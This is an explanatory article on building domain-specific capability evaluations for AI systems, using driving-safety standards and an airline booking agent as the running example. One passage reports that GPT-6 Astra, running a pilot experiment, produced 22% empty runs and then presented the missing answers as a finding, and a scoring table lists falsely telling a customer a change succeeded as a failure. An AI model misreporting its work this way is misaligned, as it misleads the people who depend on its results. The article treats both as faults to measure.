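# Designing capability evaluations for AI systems within a specified operating domain

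## Operating domains and what an evaluation within one measures

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. Many evaluations average results across many kinds of task into a single general score, so that people can rank systems. Someone who wants to deploy a system needs to know whether it will do a particular job often enough to rely on, under the conditions in which that job arises. Those conditions, when stated, are the system's operating domain. Aircraft collision-avoidance software, a driverless taxi service in a single city, and a software agent that changes airline bookings all have operating domains.

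A high general score does not show that a model can do the work of a specific domain. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

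An earlier round of the same exercise covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders at that time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every task still failed, meaning a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. Yet Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the exercise because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Someone who needs basic charts should therefore make a different decision about using these models than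 someone who needs pilot experiments, but neither could learn this from the index or the 65% average.

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and real work comes from how people build benchmarks. Hong and colleagues observe that benchmark designers often calibrate against earlier AI systems instead of human performance and favour tasks with easily graded answers, and that developers sometimes train towards the test. Averaging also contributes, because an overall score can hide a weakness in one domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks. Eleven tasks from one research organisation show that the gap between benchmark scores and real work can be large enough to change a decision, but not how large it is in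 other lines of work.

### The operating domain and the situations in it

The idea of an operating domain comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defined the "operational design domain" (ODD) in J3016, its classification of driving automation into levels. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the term in its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function" (ISO, 2022). These conditions can concern place, time, environment or the vehicle itself, such as its speed or the reach of its sensors. In the SAE classification, Level 4 and Level 5 differ only in whether the domain is limited. At both levels the system does all the driving and provides its own fallback, meaning whatever it does when it cannot continue safely, but a Level 5 system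 does so without a restricted domain.

ISO adds a note that "designed" here means "specified". The operating domain is therefore what the developer has written down. The region in which the system works well may be smaller, and an evaluation tests whether it is. Engineers have since applied the concept to aircraft, trains, ships and farm robots. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending it to AI in general, arguing that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use.

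A condition is one dimension of the domain, such as weather or type of request, together with the values it may take. Published taxonomies provide lists of conditions. A situation is one concrete set of circumstances that the system can meet inside the domain, such as encountering a cyclist at a particular junction in the rain. Road-vehicle standards distinguish a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which runs over time and includes what everyone does. Most situations worth testing are scenarios, because the difficulty lies in how they unfold.

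Some situations inside the domain will be unfamiliar, meaning that they were in neither the development data nor the designers' list of cases. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes "system-centric" generalization, the handling of situations new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalization, the handling of situations new to both the system and its developers. Unfamiliar situations are new in the developer-aware sense. Suppose an airline's engineers write a rule for passengers who have changed their surname since booking. The first such passenger is new to the software, but a correct response is evidence of the engineers' foresight and little evidence of how the software handles situations they overlooked.

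An unfamiliar situation is still inside the domain. A passenger who wants to rebook because the destination airport closed an hour ago may present a case that nobody foresaw, but if the domain includes booking changes, the agent should handle it. A request for tax advice is outside the domain, so the agent should refuse or hand the passenger over to a person. A situation can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar conditions in a new way. Ten conditions with five possible values each give 9,765,625 combinations, so a development team will have seen most of the values but only a small fraction of the combinations.

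### Repetition, unfamiliar situations and general learning

Testing whether a system "works" can mean testing whether it repeats what it has already got right, handles unfamiliar situations inside its domain, or can learn any task at all. These abilities need different tests, and Chollet's levels of generalization help distinguish them.

Repetition requires no generalization. Chollet's example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position. It faces no uncertainty, so its perfect record is no evidence that it could handle anything new. Replaying old cases after each software update is still useful because updates break things, but a perfect score shows only that the system has not got worse on those cases.

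Local generalization, which Chollet also calls robustness, is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution, given many earlier examples from the same source. An image classifier has it if it can tell unseen cats from unseen dogs after training on many labelled pictures. Machine learning developers usually measure this level of generalization by setting aside a random part of their data, training on the rest, and scoring the system on the part they set aside. The weakness for domain evaluation is that both parts have the same gaps. If nobody recorded a flooded underpass, neither the training data nor the test will include one.

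Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Driving in the real world is one of Chollet's examples. Extreme generalization extends this to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet gives humans as the example and proposes the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract puzzles, to test machines for it.

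A domain evaluation measures how well a system handles unfamiliar situations inside the domain. It covers local generalization and the part of broad generalization that falls within the stated conditions. A taxi service confined to one city needs less breadth than a car that must drive anywhere, but it will still encounter events that its engineers never listed. Chollet accepts that measuring skill at one task is entirely appropriate when the end goal is the task exactly as first specified, but calls it deficient when the system must deal with circumstances its creator did not plan for. A system working in an open environment must deal with such circumstances even when its domain is tightly bounded.

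Strong general learning ability probably helps a system handle unfamiliar situations, but it takes evidence to show that a test of generality can stand in for many domain tests. Epoch's two models topped a broad index and still missed one organisation's standard for its own staff, so good general results should not be assumed to carry over to a particular domain. A system can also work well in its domain without general ability, as collision-avoidance software does without being able to learn chess.

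Chollet requires that the tasks in a general test be unknown beforehand to the developers as well as to the system, because developers who know the tasks can solve them in advance and build the solutions in. The same requirement applies to domain evaluations. Developers must not see the individual test cases, but the domain itself can and should be public.

### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

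ISO 21448 covers hazards that older safety standards left aside, where a vehicle with no faults does something dangerous because its specification has a gap or the situation exceeds its abilities. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that has no fault but mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software error.

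To organise the search for such cases, the standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour.

| | System behaves safely | System behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1: confirm that it stays so | Area 2: evaluate the risk of each case and reduce it |
| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4: harmless, though nobody can point to it as evidence | Area 3: search for cases and estimate how often they occur |

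The columns describe what a particular system does. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes the standard as describing hazardous scenarios as those "causing hazardous behavior". The same foggy crossing can therefore be in Area 1 for one car and Area 2 for another, and a software update can move it from one area to the other. When a failure costs money or frustrates people but endangers nobody, as with the airline agent, the same grid works with columns labeled "passes" and "fails".

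Cases move across the grid as work proceeds. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, describes how developers first verify the system against known hazardous scenarios and then validate it by looking for unknown ones, which join the known list once found. The developers can then improve the system, restrict its functions or arrange for it to hand over control. Restriction is a legitimate remedy, but it changes the domain, so any earlier tests were run for a different domain from the one now on offer.

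According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly, and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Unknown scenarios call for statistical testing because nobody can write a test for a situation nobody has thought of, but a large enough sample of real operation will contain such situations at about the rate at which they happen.

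The grid is also useful for machine learning because it has room for situations with no training data, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown and unsafe, and inputs from outside the operating domain as an example of the known and unsafe. This pairing is useful but imprecise. Designers may have listed snow-covered stop signs without collecting any pictures of them, in which case the signs are known but outside the training distribution. The bottom row of the grid is for unknown situations, and a lack of training data alone does not make a situation unknown.

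The standard has two weaknesses that matter for evaluation design. It suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* points out, gives no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. It also presumes, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes, that developers can complete their specifications well enough before deployment to rule out unreasonable risk. The grid helps a team sort what it has found, but estimating how much remains in Area 3 requires sampling and statistics.

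### The claim at the end, and the steps towards it

A domain evaluation should end in a claim that gives an upper bound on a specific system's failure rate in a specific domain, and the confidence level for that bound. For the airline agent, the claim might be "Version 4, handling booking changes in English for tickets sold on the airline's own site, fails on at most one request in 200, with 95% confidence."

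"This often" refers to the operating profile, that is, how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. If π(s) is the probability that the next situation is s, and f(s) the probability that the system fails in s, the failure rate is

p = Σ π(s) · f(s),

summed over all situations in the domain. The claim is that p does not exceed a stated limit. "95% confidence" describes the test procedure: if the true failure rate were above the limit, the procedure would let the system through at most 5% of the time. ISO makes a similar division. Its acceptance criterion expresses the tolerable risk, for example one accident in so many kilometres, and its validation target is the result that would support it, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

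Each part of the claim can become outdated. Retraining creates a different system, adding refunds creates a different domain, and a holiday rush or a strike changes π(s) even though the software and the rules stay the same.

The overall rate can also conceal the very ability in question. Let u be the share of real situations that are unfamiliar. Then

p = (1 − u) · p(familiar) + u · p(unfamiliar).

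Suppose a system meets unfamiliar situations 2% of the time, fails in 20% of those, and fails in 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.5% (0.4% from unfamiliar situations plus 0.098% from the rest), so unfamiliar situations account for about four fifths of its failures. A test that left them out would give a failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the true figure. An evaluation should therefore report the failure rate for unfamiliar situations separately, as well as the total.

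The work leading to such a claim follows roughly this order, though people often return to an earlier step because of what they find at a later one.

1. Write down the operating domain, condition by condition, precisely enough that two people would agree whether a given situation falls inside it.
2. Set the pass criterion, the rule that decides whether the system handled a situation, and settle when a fallback counts as a pass.
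3. Choose the test cases, each of them a situation in executable form with its pass criterion attached. To estimate a failure rate, draw or weight them in proportion to the operating profile.
4. Create unfamiliar situations, check that they really are absent from the development data and the designers' list, and score the responses.
5. Measure coverage, the share of the listed conditions or combinations that the tests have exercised at least once.
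6. Work out how many tests the chosen limit and confidence require, preferably before running any.
7. Compare the results with real operation, where the operating profile may differ from the assumed one.
8. Report the claim together with the system version, the domain and the assumptions on which it depends, so that a reader can tell when it no longer applies.

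## Writing down the operating domain

A written operating domain lists the conditions, the values each may take, and the rules that connect them, and it states what the system should do at the edge of the domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) provides much of this description for automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a handover point and the car drives itself to a free space. The conditions include rain, fog, snow, lighting, road surface and the car's speed.

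### From a list of conditions to a boundary

Each condition needs measurable values. Testers will disagree about what counts as "foggy", so the valet-parking description grades fog by visibility, from 1,610 metres or more in the mildest band to less than 60 metres in the thickest. Bands should not overlap or leave gaps, so that every situation has exactly one value for each condition.

The author also has to decide how to treat anything the description leaves out. ASAM OpenODD, a description format from an automotive standards association, allows either a restrictive definition, which excludes anything unlisted from the domain, or a permissive one, which includes it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adopts both options for farm machinery.

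When a domain lists values for a condition, such as language, it is more cautious to treat unlisted values as outside the domain. If nobody listed Portuguese, the agent need not handle it. This restrictive reading fails when a whole condition is missing. Every request arrives at some hour, so if the domain never mentions the time of day, the restrictive reading would exclude every request. Readers will probably assume that the domain covers all hours, although nobody decided that. An author who means "any hour" should write it down.

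Some values constrain others. In the example that Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, give, a road domain that includes trucks must have lanes wider than 2.6 metres. If the n conditions have value sets V₁ to Vₙ, the domain is

D = {(v₁, …, vₙ) ∈ V₁ × … × Vₙ : the combination satisfies every rule}.

The rules should separate combinations that cannot occur from combinations that the system is not meant to handle. Snow on the floor of a heated underground garage cannot occur, so the author can delete it. Snow on an open car park does occur, even if the description excludes it, and deleting that combination would remove the tests of what the car does when snow begins to fall.

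A description of the operating domain must state what the system does at the boundary. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what an AI agent can be trusted to do. The agent must recognise when a request, resource or state is outside its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or escalate as the record specifies. For instance, a market research agent should refuse to take any action on margin calls.

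The record also includes who takes over. Some agents handle whole tasks and ask a person for help when uncertain, but people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and inattentive. An agent that works without approval must reach a safe state by itself, and its owner must have tested that state.

A machine-readable description makes these choices easier to check. Skoglund and colleagues wrote theirs in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and it has no default for the direction of travel, so the author must choose left or right. They also want version control to record every change with its reason and approval. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railways, points out that retraining a model after its surroundings drift also means revising the documented domain, a long and costly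 process. A team in a hurry may therefore retrain the model without updating the document.

### Where the conditions come from

Developers usually start from a published taxonomy. ISO 34503 (2023) sets requirements for one whose top-level branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other vehicles. It drew on the 2020 edition of BSI's *PAS 1883*, which was itself a taxonomy, but the 2025 edition is a guide to applying ISO 34503. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) criticises ISO and BSI for calling their lists taxonomies of the design domain, when the lists describe the conditions that can exist and a developer still has to choose among them.

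The six-layer model offers another way to go through a driving scene. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended it from motorways to cities. The layers are:

1. the road network, with permanent signs, markings and traffic lights
2. roadside structures, such as buildings and guardrails
3. temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks
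4. dynamic objects, such as vehicles, pedestrians and animals
5. environmental conditions, such as rain and light
6. digital information, including the current state of a traffic light

The model's layers separate a tree that is falling (layer 4) from one already lying across the road (layer 3). This level of detail makes the model a good checklist, since a designer who works through the layers will consider cases such as fallen trees.

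A taxonomy written for one job tends to miss what is distinctive about another. Felske and colleagues found that the road models did not cover farm work itself. A harvester changes the field as it goes, and driving is only a means to the harvest. They added a seventh layer for the work process, in which a condition can change value when a stated trigger occurs. Taxonomies differ even for road vehicles. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Mendiboure and colleagues compared several taxonomies and arrived at six categories, among them digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities, neither of which is a top-level branch of ISO 34503.

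A taxonomy is also a tree, so it expresses relations poorly. It can list "van" and "pedestrian" but not that the van hides the pedestrian. An ontology can, because it formally describes entities, their properties and the relations between them. Software can also search an ontology for contradictions. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds one on the six layers, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex domains need this richer structure before anyone attaches probabilities to the conditions. An ontology still contains only the relations its authors knew about, and some relations, such as those that depend on the weather, are very hard to write down in advance.

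Hazard analysis works backwards from a harm to its possible causes. For valet parking, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance first drew a graph of the car's abilities and the environmental conditions each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the light and the angle of the sun. They then used a fault tree to trace the events that could lead to one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object. Analysing the braking step added wet, snow-covered and gravel surfaces, which they would have missed by studying only the camera.

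They then refined the limits by fitting a decision tree to simulation runs. A person needs to check the printed rules, because two of them conflict. For the same light and fog, one rule puts the car outside its domain above 43.79 km/h and another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain satisfies both.

The same backward reasoning works for software agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists the people an agent affects, identifies what each values, turns those values into possible losses, and looks for behaviour that could cause them. Its example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a conflicting work meeting and emails the colleagues the reason. The analysis produces a condition that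 a list of scheduling problems would probably omit, which is whether an event contains details that should be kept private from the people the agent writes to.

Hazard analysis can find only the conditions behind harms that somebody has thought of. It also tends to miss conditions, such as an unusual fare rule, that cause mundane but frequent failures.

### Deriving the domain from operating data

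When experts cannot write the description in advance, they can try to recover it from records of operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state xᵢ as a point in a space with one dimension per condition. Around each point they place a smooth bump,

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

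which equals 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ controls how quickly it falls in each dimension. The method sets these widths from the typical gap between neighbouring records, so that bumps in well-recorded regions join up while isolated records have little reach. It then combines the bumps into one score,

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

and counts x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. Two records that each contribute 0.5 give a score of 0.75. If the developers also have examples of states outside the domain, the method shrinks the most influential bumps until each of those examples scores below a fixed ceiling. The threshold comes from records held back for the purpose, and the developers choose what share of similar future states they are willing to exclude by mistake.

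Christensen and colleagues tested the method on prototype vertical and horizontal components of ACAS X, the next-generation collision-avoidance system for aircraft, because they already knew the operating domain of each. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. At every threshold, more than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted were inside the known domain. Accepting every point would have given 79% for the vertical component and 74% for the horizontal one.

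The method also rejected many points inside the domains. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of future states similar to the records, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The 10% applies to states that resemble the records, but half the validation points were drawn evenly from the full parameter ranges, large parts of which the records do not cover.

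A simpler method, drawing the tightest convex shape around the data, errs toward accepting too much because it fills in holes. In a test that removed a region from the vertical domain, the convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples from the region to exclude.

Data show the conditions a system has operated in, which differ from those it should work in. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a domain derived from data includes unsafe conditions if they appear in the records and omits valid ones if they do not. Omitting valid conditions is a serious problem for an evaluation of unfamiliar situations. These are absent from the development data by definition, so a domain drawn closely around that data excludes most of them, and the system can no longer fail them.

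A derived domain is therefore more useful for checking a written one than for replacing it. Recorded states outside the written domain suggest that the description is missing a value or that the system is being used where it should not be. Parts of the written domain with no records nearby are good places to look for unfamiliar situations. Felske and colleagues recommend a similar check that involves drafting scenarios from the description, seeing what it fails to cover, revising it, and repeating until it stops changing.

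### The domain of a language-model agent

The six-layer model leaves out goals, values and norms because it describes only what an observer could physically see. For a language-model agent, these make up much of the domain. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, gives the agent a database, tools and a written policy, and has a second language model play the customer. In one airline case, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to change flights. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking. With a different fare or version of the policy, the same request would require a different action.

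The description of such an agent therefore needs to include the user's intent, the state of the tools, the agent's permissions and the text of the policy. Permissions are written as two lists, of permitted and prohibited actions, and Hsu and colleagues want these lists compared with what the running system allows. For example, a policy may limit the agent to reading records while its login also lets it change them. The state of a tool includes what is known about the data it returns. Doshi and colleagues propose labels for whether the data are confidential and whether anyone has verified them, and they allow "unsure" as a value, which is often the correct one.

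Khlaaf proposes five categories for AI in general, and they help to find conditions that a list built around tools and policies would omit:

- **Application or domain** is the field of use, here customer service in air travel.
- **Users and agents** covers everyone involved, including a passenger whose booking somebody else is changing and the staff who take over.
- **Vector** is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as input data, the model or an interface to a tool.
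- **Protected characteristics** include language, age and disability.
- **Assets** include money and passenger records.

Khlaaf uses the categories as columns in a table of hazards and wants assessors to consider each one even where they see no risk. None of the categories covers policy text, which the airline agent needs, but Khlaaf encourages developers to add their own categories.

The airline agent used as an example from here on has six conditions that vary.

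| Condition | Values | Number | Where the value comes from in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request type | Flight change, cabin change, baggage change, correction of passenger details, cancellation | 5 | The conversation |
| Fare class | Basic economy, economy, business | 3 | The booking record |
| Customer information | Complete, missing, contradictory | 3 | The conversation, compared with the booking |
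| Tools | Working, timing out, returning stale data | 3 | Tool logs and the age of the data |
| Language | English, Spanish, French, German | 4 | The conversation |
| Policy version | Old rules, new rules | 2 | The date of purchase |

Together, the conditions that vary make 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 1,080 full combinations. A claim about English alone would cover 270 of them. Other conditions are fixed, so they do not add to the count: the airline sold the ticket on its own site, and the agent may read and change bookings but may not issue refunds.

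The values still need rules for awkward cases. A customer may leave out a booking reference and also give two different surnames. In the example, this request counts as contradictory, so that each request has only one value. A customer who wants two things makes two requests, one after the other.

All 1,080 combinations can occur. If the airline had abolished basic economy when it introduced the new rules, a basic economy ticket under the new rules would be impossible, and removing that pair of values would cut 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 180 combinations and leave 900. Customers will ask to change flights on basic economy tickets whatever the policy allows, so those requests stay in the domain, and the correct response is to refuse them.

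To set the boundary, the airline can borrow from the τ-bench policy, which *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces. Under that policy, the agent denies requests that break the policy and transfers the customer to a person only if the request is beyond the actions available to it. A refund request or a message in Portuguese therefore goes to a person. So does any request during a long outage, and the airline has to choose how long an outage can last before the agent transfers customers. In the example, a tool that times out is inside the domain for up to five minutes, after which the agent transfers the customer.

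Each combination in the table contains many situations. One customer wants an earlier flight, and another's destination airport closed an hour ago. Both may be asking for a flight change on an economy ticket, in English, with complete information and working tools, under the new rules. An unfamiliar situation can therefore fall in one of the most ordinary combinations.

### Common faults

A domain may be too vague to test if careful people disagree about whether a case is inside it or which rule applies. An easy way to check is to have two people separately sort the same sample of real requests. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks that had no uniquely correct answer because the policy was ambiguous. The maintainers of a later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 of its 50 airline tasks, including all seven. They changed the customers' instructions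 or the expected actions but not the policy, so anyone who writes a new task will face the same ambiguity.

One such clause lets the agent offer compensation to a customer who complains of a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking. Read literally, it gives nothing to a delayed passenger who keeps the booking, although the intended rule doesn't require a change or cancellation. *PolicyBank* (2026) links this clause to problems in tasks 2, 27 and 38, and the numbers 2 and 27 are also on the list of seven.

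A team can also narrow the domain until the system passes. If the airline dropped contradictory information, stale data and one language, 360 of the 1,080 combinations would remain. The measured failure rate might drop sharply even though the agent hadn't improved and customers still sent the excluded requests. A reader can detect this in the version history when new exclusions follow failed tests. ISO 34503 separately defines a target operational domain, the conditions in which the vehicle will be expected to operate. If the airline likewise wrote down its target before testing, a reader could see how much of it the final domain leaves out. Narrowing is a reasonable response to failure when the agent reliably hands over the requests it no longer handles and the airline has staff to take them.

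Omitted conditions show up as unexplained differences in results between cases with the same description. Suppose two requests have identical values for all six conditions, but over twenty runs each, the agent nearly always handles one and nearly always fails the other. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so a condition missing from the table must matter. It might be the length of the conversation, or whether the caller is changing a relative's booking, which Khlaaf's category of users would have suggested. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single pass and a single failure would be weak evidence of a missing condition.

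Finally, a description may depend on conditions that nobody can observe in use. ISO 34503 covers neither the monitoring of conditions nor the basic procedures for testing them. The designer of a test for the airline agent knows that the data are stale because the designer made them so, but in operation a stale seat count looks the same as a fresh one. Someone who tries to fill in the table from real logs will notice the problem, because they will have to leave a column blank. The airline can replace "stale" with something it can record, such as "last updated more than ten minutes ago", and use the same definition in its tests. Intent is harder to record, because a customer who asks about changing a flight may want compensation instead. The airline can record the request as the customer finally confirmed it, but this leaves out customers who give up before that point, and they may be the ones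 the agent misunderstood.

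## Deciding what counts as handling a situation

For the airline agent, the pass criterion could require a correct final booking, the customer's agreement to the change and the right price. The team should write this rule before running the tests, because people who have already seen a response tend to find reasons to accept it. Suppose the agent moves a passenger to a flight a day later than the one requested. A grader may decide that the customer would probably have agreed, and a team close to its launch date may call the case ambiguous and drop it. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, puts defining the success criterion first, before collecting any data. Its examples include numerical thresholds, such as users rating at least 70% of answers positively.

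The criterion should cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts policy violations, unauthorized actions and privacy breaches as failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no one is harmed, but anyone who guessed a reference could have gained access the same way. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, scores the process separately for this reason.

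### Judging a response without an answer key

Most benchmarks come with a correct response for each test case. An evaluator who finds an unfamiliar situation in the logs, or generates one with software, starts without a correct response. Sometimes the policy gives one, but if a passenger's destination airport closed an hour ago and the policy does not mention closures, several responses may be acceptable. The evaluator can still decide before the test how to judge the response.

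One way is to list things the system must never do. Rabanser and colleagues use such constraints for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent must not expose another customer's data, change a booking without the customer's consent, charge or refund the wrong amount, skip the identity check, or make exceptions to the policy under pressure. These rules apply to any request, including one that nobody anticipated.

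Constraints matter most for steps that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' runs on τ-bench with correct runs of the same tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional difference in the number of steps that changed a booking was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% lower odds for steps that only looked something up. Part of this gap comes from the grading, because τ-bench checks the final state of the database, which lookups cannot alter. Satisfying the constraints does not show that the agent did its job, since an agent that never acts breaks none of them.

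Experts can judge whether the agent did the job. OpenAI says human judgement is the most accurate kind of grading, but warns that it is slow and expensive and that experts disagree. It recommends refining the scorecard over several rounds of review and including sample responses for different scores. For the closed airport, the airline could ask two experienced staff to list the acceptable responses independently, before seeing what the agent did. If they cannot agree, the policy probably has a gap, and the airline should report the case separately instead of scoring it as a pass or a failure.

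A reference system can sometimes calculate the correct answer. For example, the airline's existing pricing software can work out what a flight change should cost, even for an itinerary nobody has tested, but it cannot check whether the agent understood the customer. A reference built on the same language model as the agent is a weaker check. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that shared a model tended to fail together.

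A language model can also grade the responses, which makes it affordable to grade thousands of them. According to OpenAI, strong graders such as GPT-4.1 agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. However, model graders tend to favour longer responses, and the order in which they read two responses can affect their choice.

Agreement with human graders is a poor measure of a model grader when failures are rare. If the agent fails 0.5% of requests, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect human grader 99.5% of the time and catches no failures. A grader that catches every failure but also rejects 1% of good responses would report a failure rate of about 1.5%, three times the true figure. The team should have people grade a sample with many failures, then report separately the share of failures the grader missed and the share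 of good responses it rejected.

A metamorphic test compares two responses, so it doesn't need to know the correct answer to either. The tester changes the input in a way that should change the output in a known way, or not at all. If x is the original test case, T the change to the input and g the expected change to the output, a correct system f satisfies

f(T(x)) = g(f(x)).

For the airline agent, such tests could include:

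- translating a request from English into Spanish, which should leave the final booking the same
- changing the ticket in a flight-change request from economy to basic economy, which should turn the change into a refusal
- adding a second passenger with the same fare, which should double the fare difference

If the two responses break the expected relation, at least one is wrong, though the test does not show which. Two wrong responses can also satisfy the relation. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses a request in both English and Spanish passes the translation test.

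The tester also has to check that the altered input means what it should. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase their tasks without changing the meaning, but two of their published examples do change it. In one, "I'll have 3 checked bags" became "I'll have a few bags with me", three in total, which omits that the bags are checked. Losing a detail like this can make a good agent look fragile. In the other, a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became a question about Paris, which solves two steps for the agent and can make a weak agent look robust.

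### Refusals and handovers

A refusal is a pass when the policy forbids the request. Rabanser and colleagues instructed their model grader to count declining a forbidden cancellation as correct, even if the customer asked for it. A handover is a pass when the request is outside the agent's domain or permissions. Pan and colleagues go further and count a request for human review as a success when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. This rule needs a limit, because an agent could avoid making any wrong changes by handing over every request.

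Suppose an agent should complete 850 of 1,000 requests itself. A cautious agent transfers 400 of them to a person and makes 2 mistakes in the 450 it attempts. A bolder agent transfers 20 and makes 8 mistakes in the other 830. Both handle the remaining 150 correctly. If every transfer counts as a pass, the cautious agent has a failure rate of 0.2% and the bolder one 0.8%. If unnecessary transfers count as failures, the rates are 40.2% and 2.8%. The airline needs to see mistakes and unnecessary transfers separately, because the better choice depends on how serious a mistake is and how many staff can take transfers.

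The scoring table for the airline agent therefore has a separate column for unnecessary fallbacks. Only the last column counts toward the failure rate, and the airline sets a separate limit for unnecessary fallbacks before testing.

| Situation | Pass | Unnecessary fallback | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight change that the policy allows | Makes the requested change at the right price after the customer confirms it | Transfers the customer | Books the wrong flight, charges the wrong price or skips the confirmation |
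| Flight change on a basic economy ticket | Refuses, explains why and suggests cancelling and rebooking | Transfers the customer | Changes the flight, or cancels it without consent |
| Refund request | Transfers the customer | None, since a transfer is correct | Promises a refund, or refuses without a transfer |
| Request with two different surnames | Asks which is right, and transfers the customer only if that fails | Transfers without asking | Guesses and changes the booking |
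| Booking tool times out | Retries for up to five minutes, then transfers the customer | Transfers at the first error | Tells the customer that the change went through |
| Seat data more than ten minutes old | Refreshes the data before offering a seat | Transfers without trying to refresh | Sells a seat that is no longer free |
| Destination airport closed an hour ago | Gives a response on the experts' list | Transfers, if the list does not include a transfer | Breaks a constraint, or gives a harmful response outside the list |

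A response that breaks a constraint fails, whatever happens next. If the agent cancels the wrong booking and then transfers the customer, the transfer limits the damage, but the response still fails.

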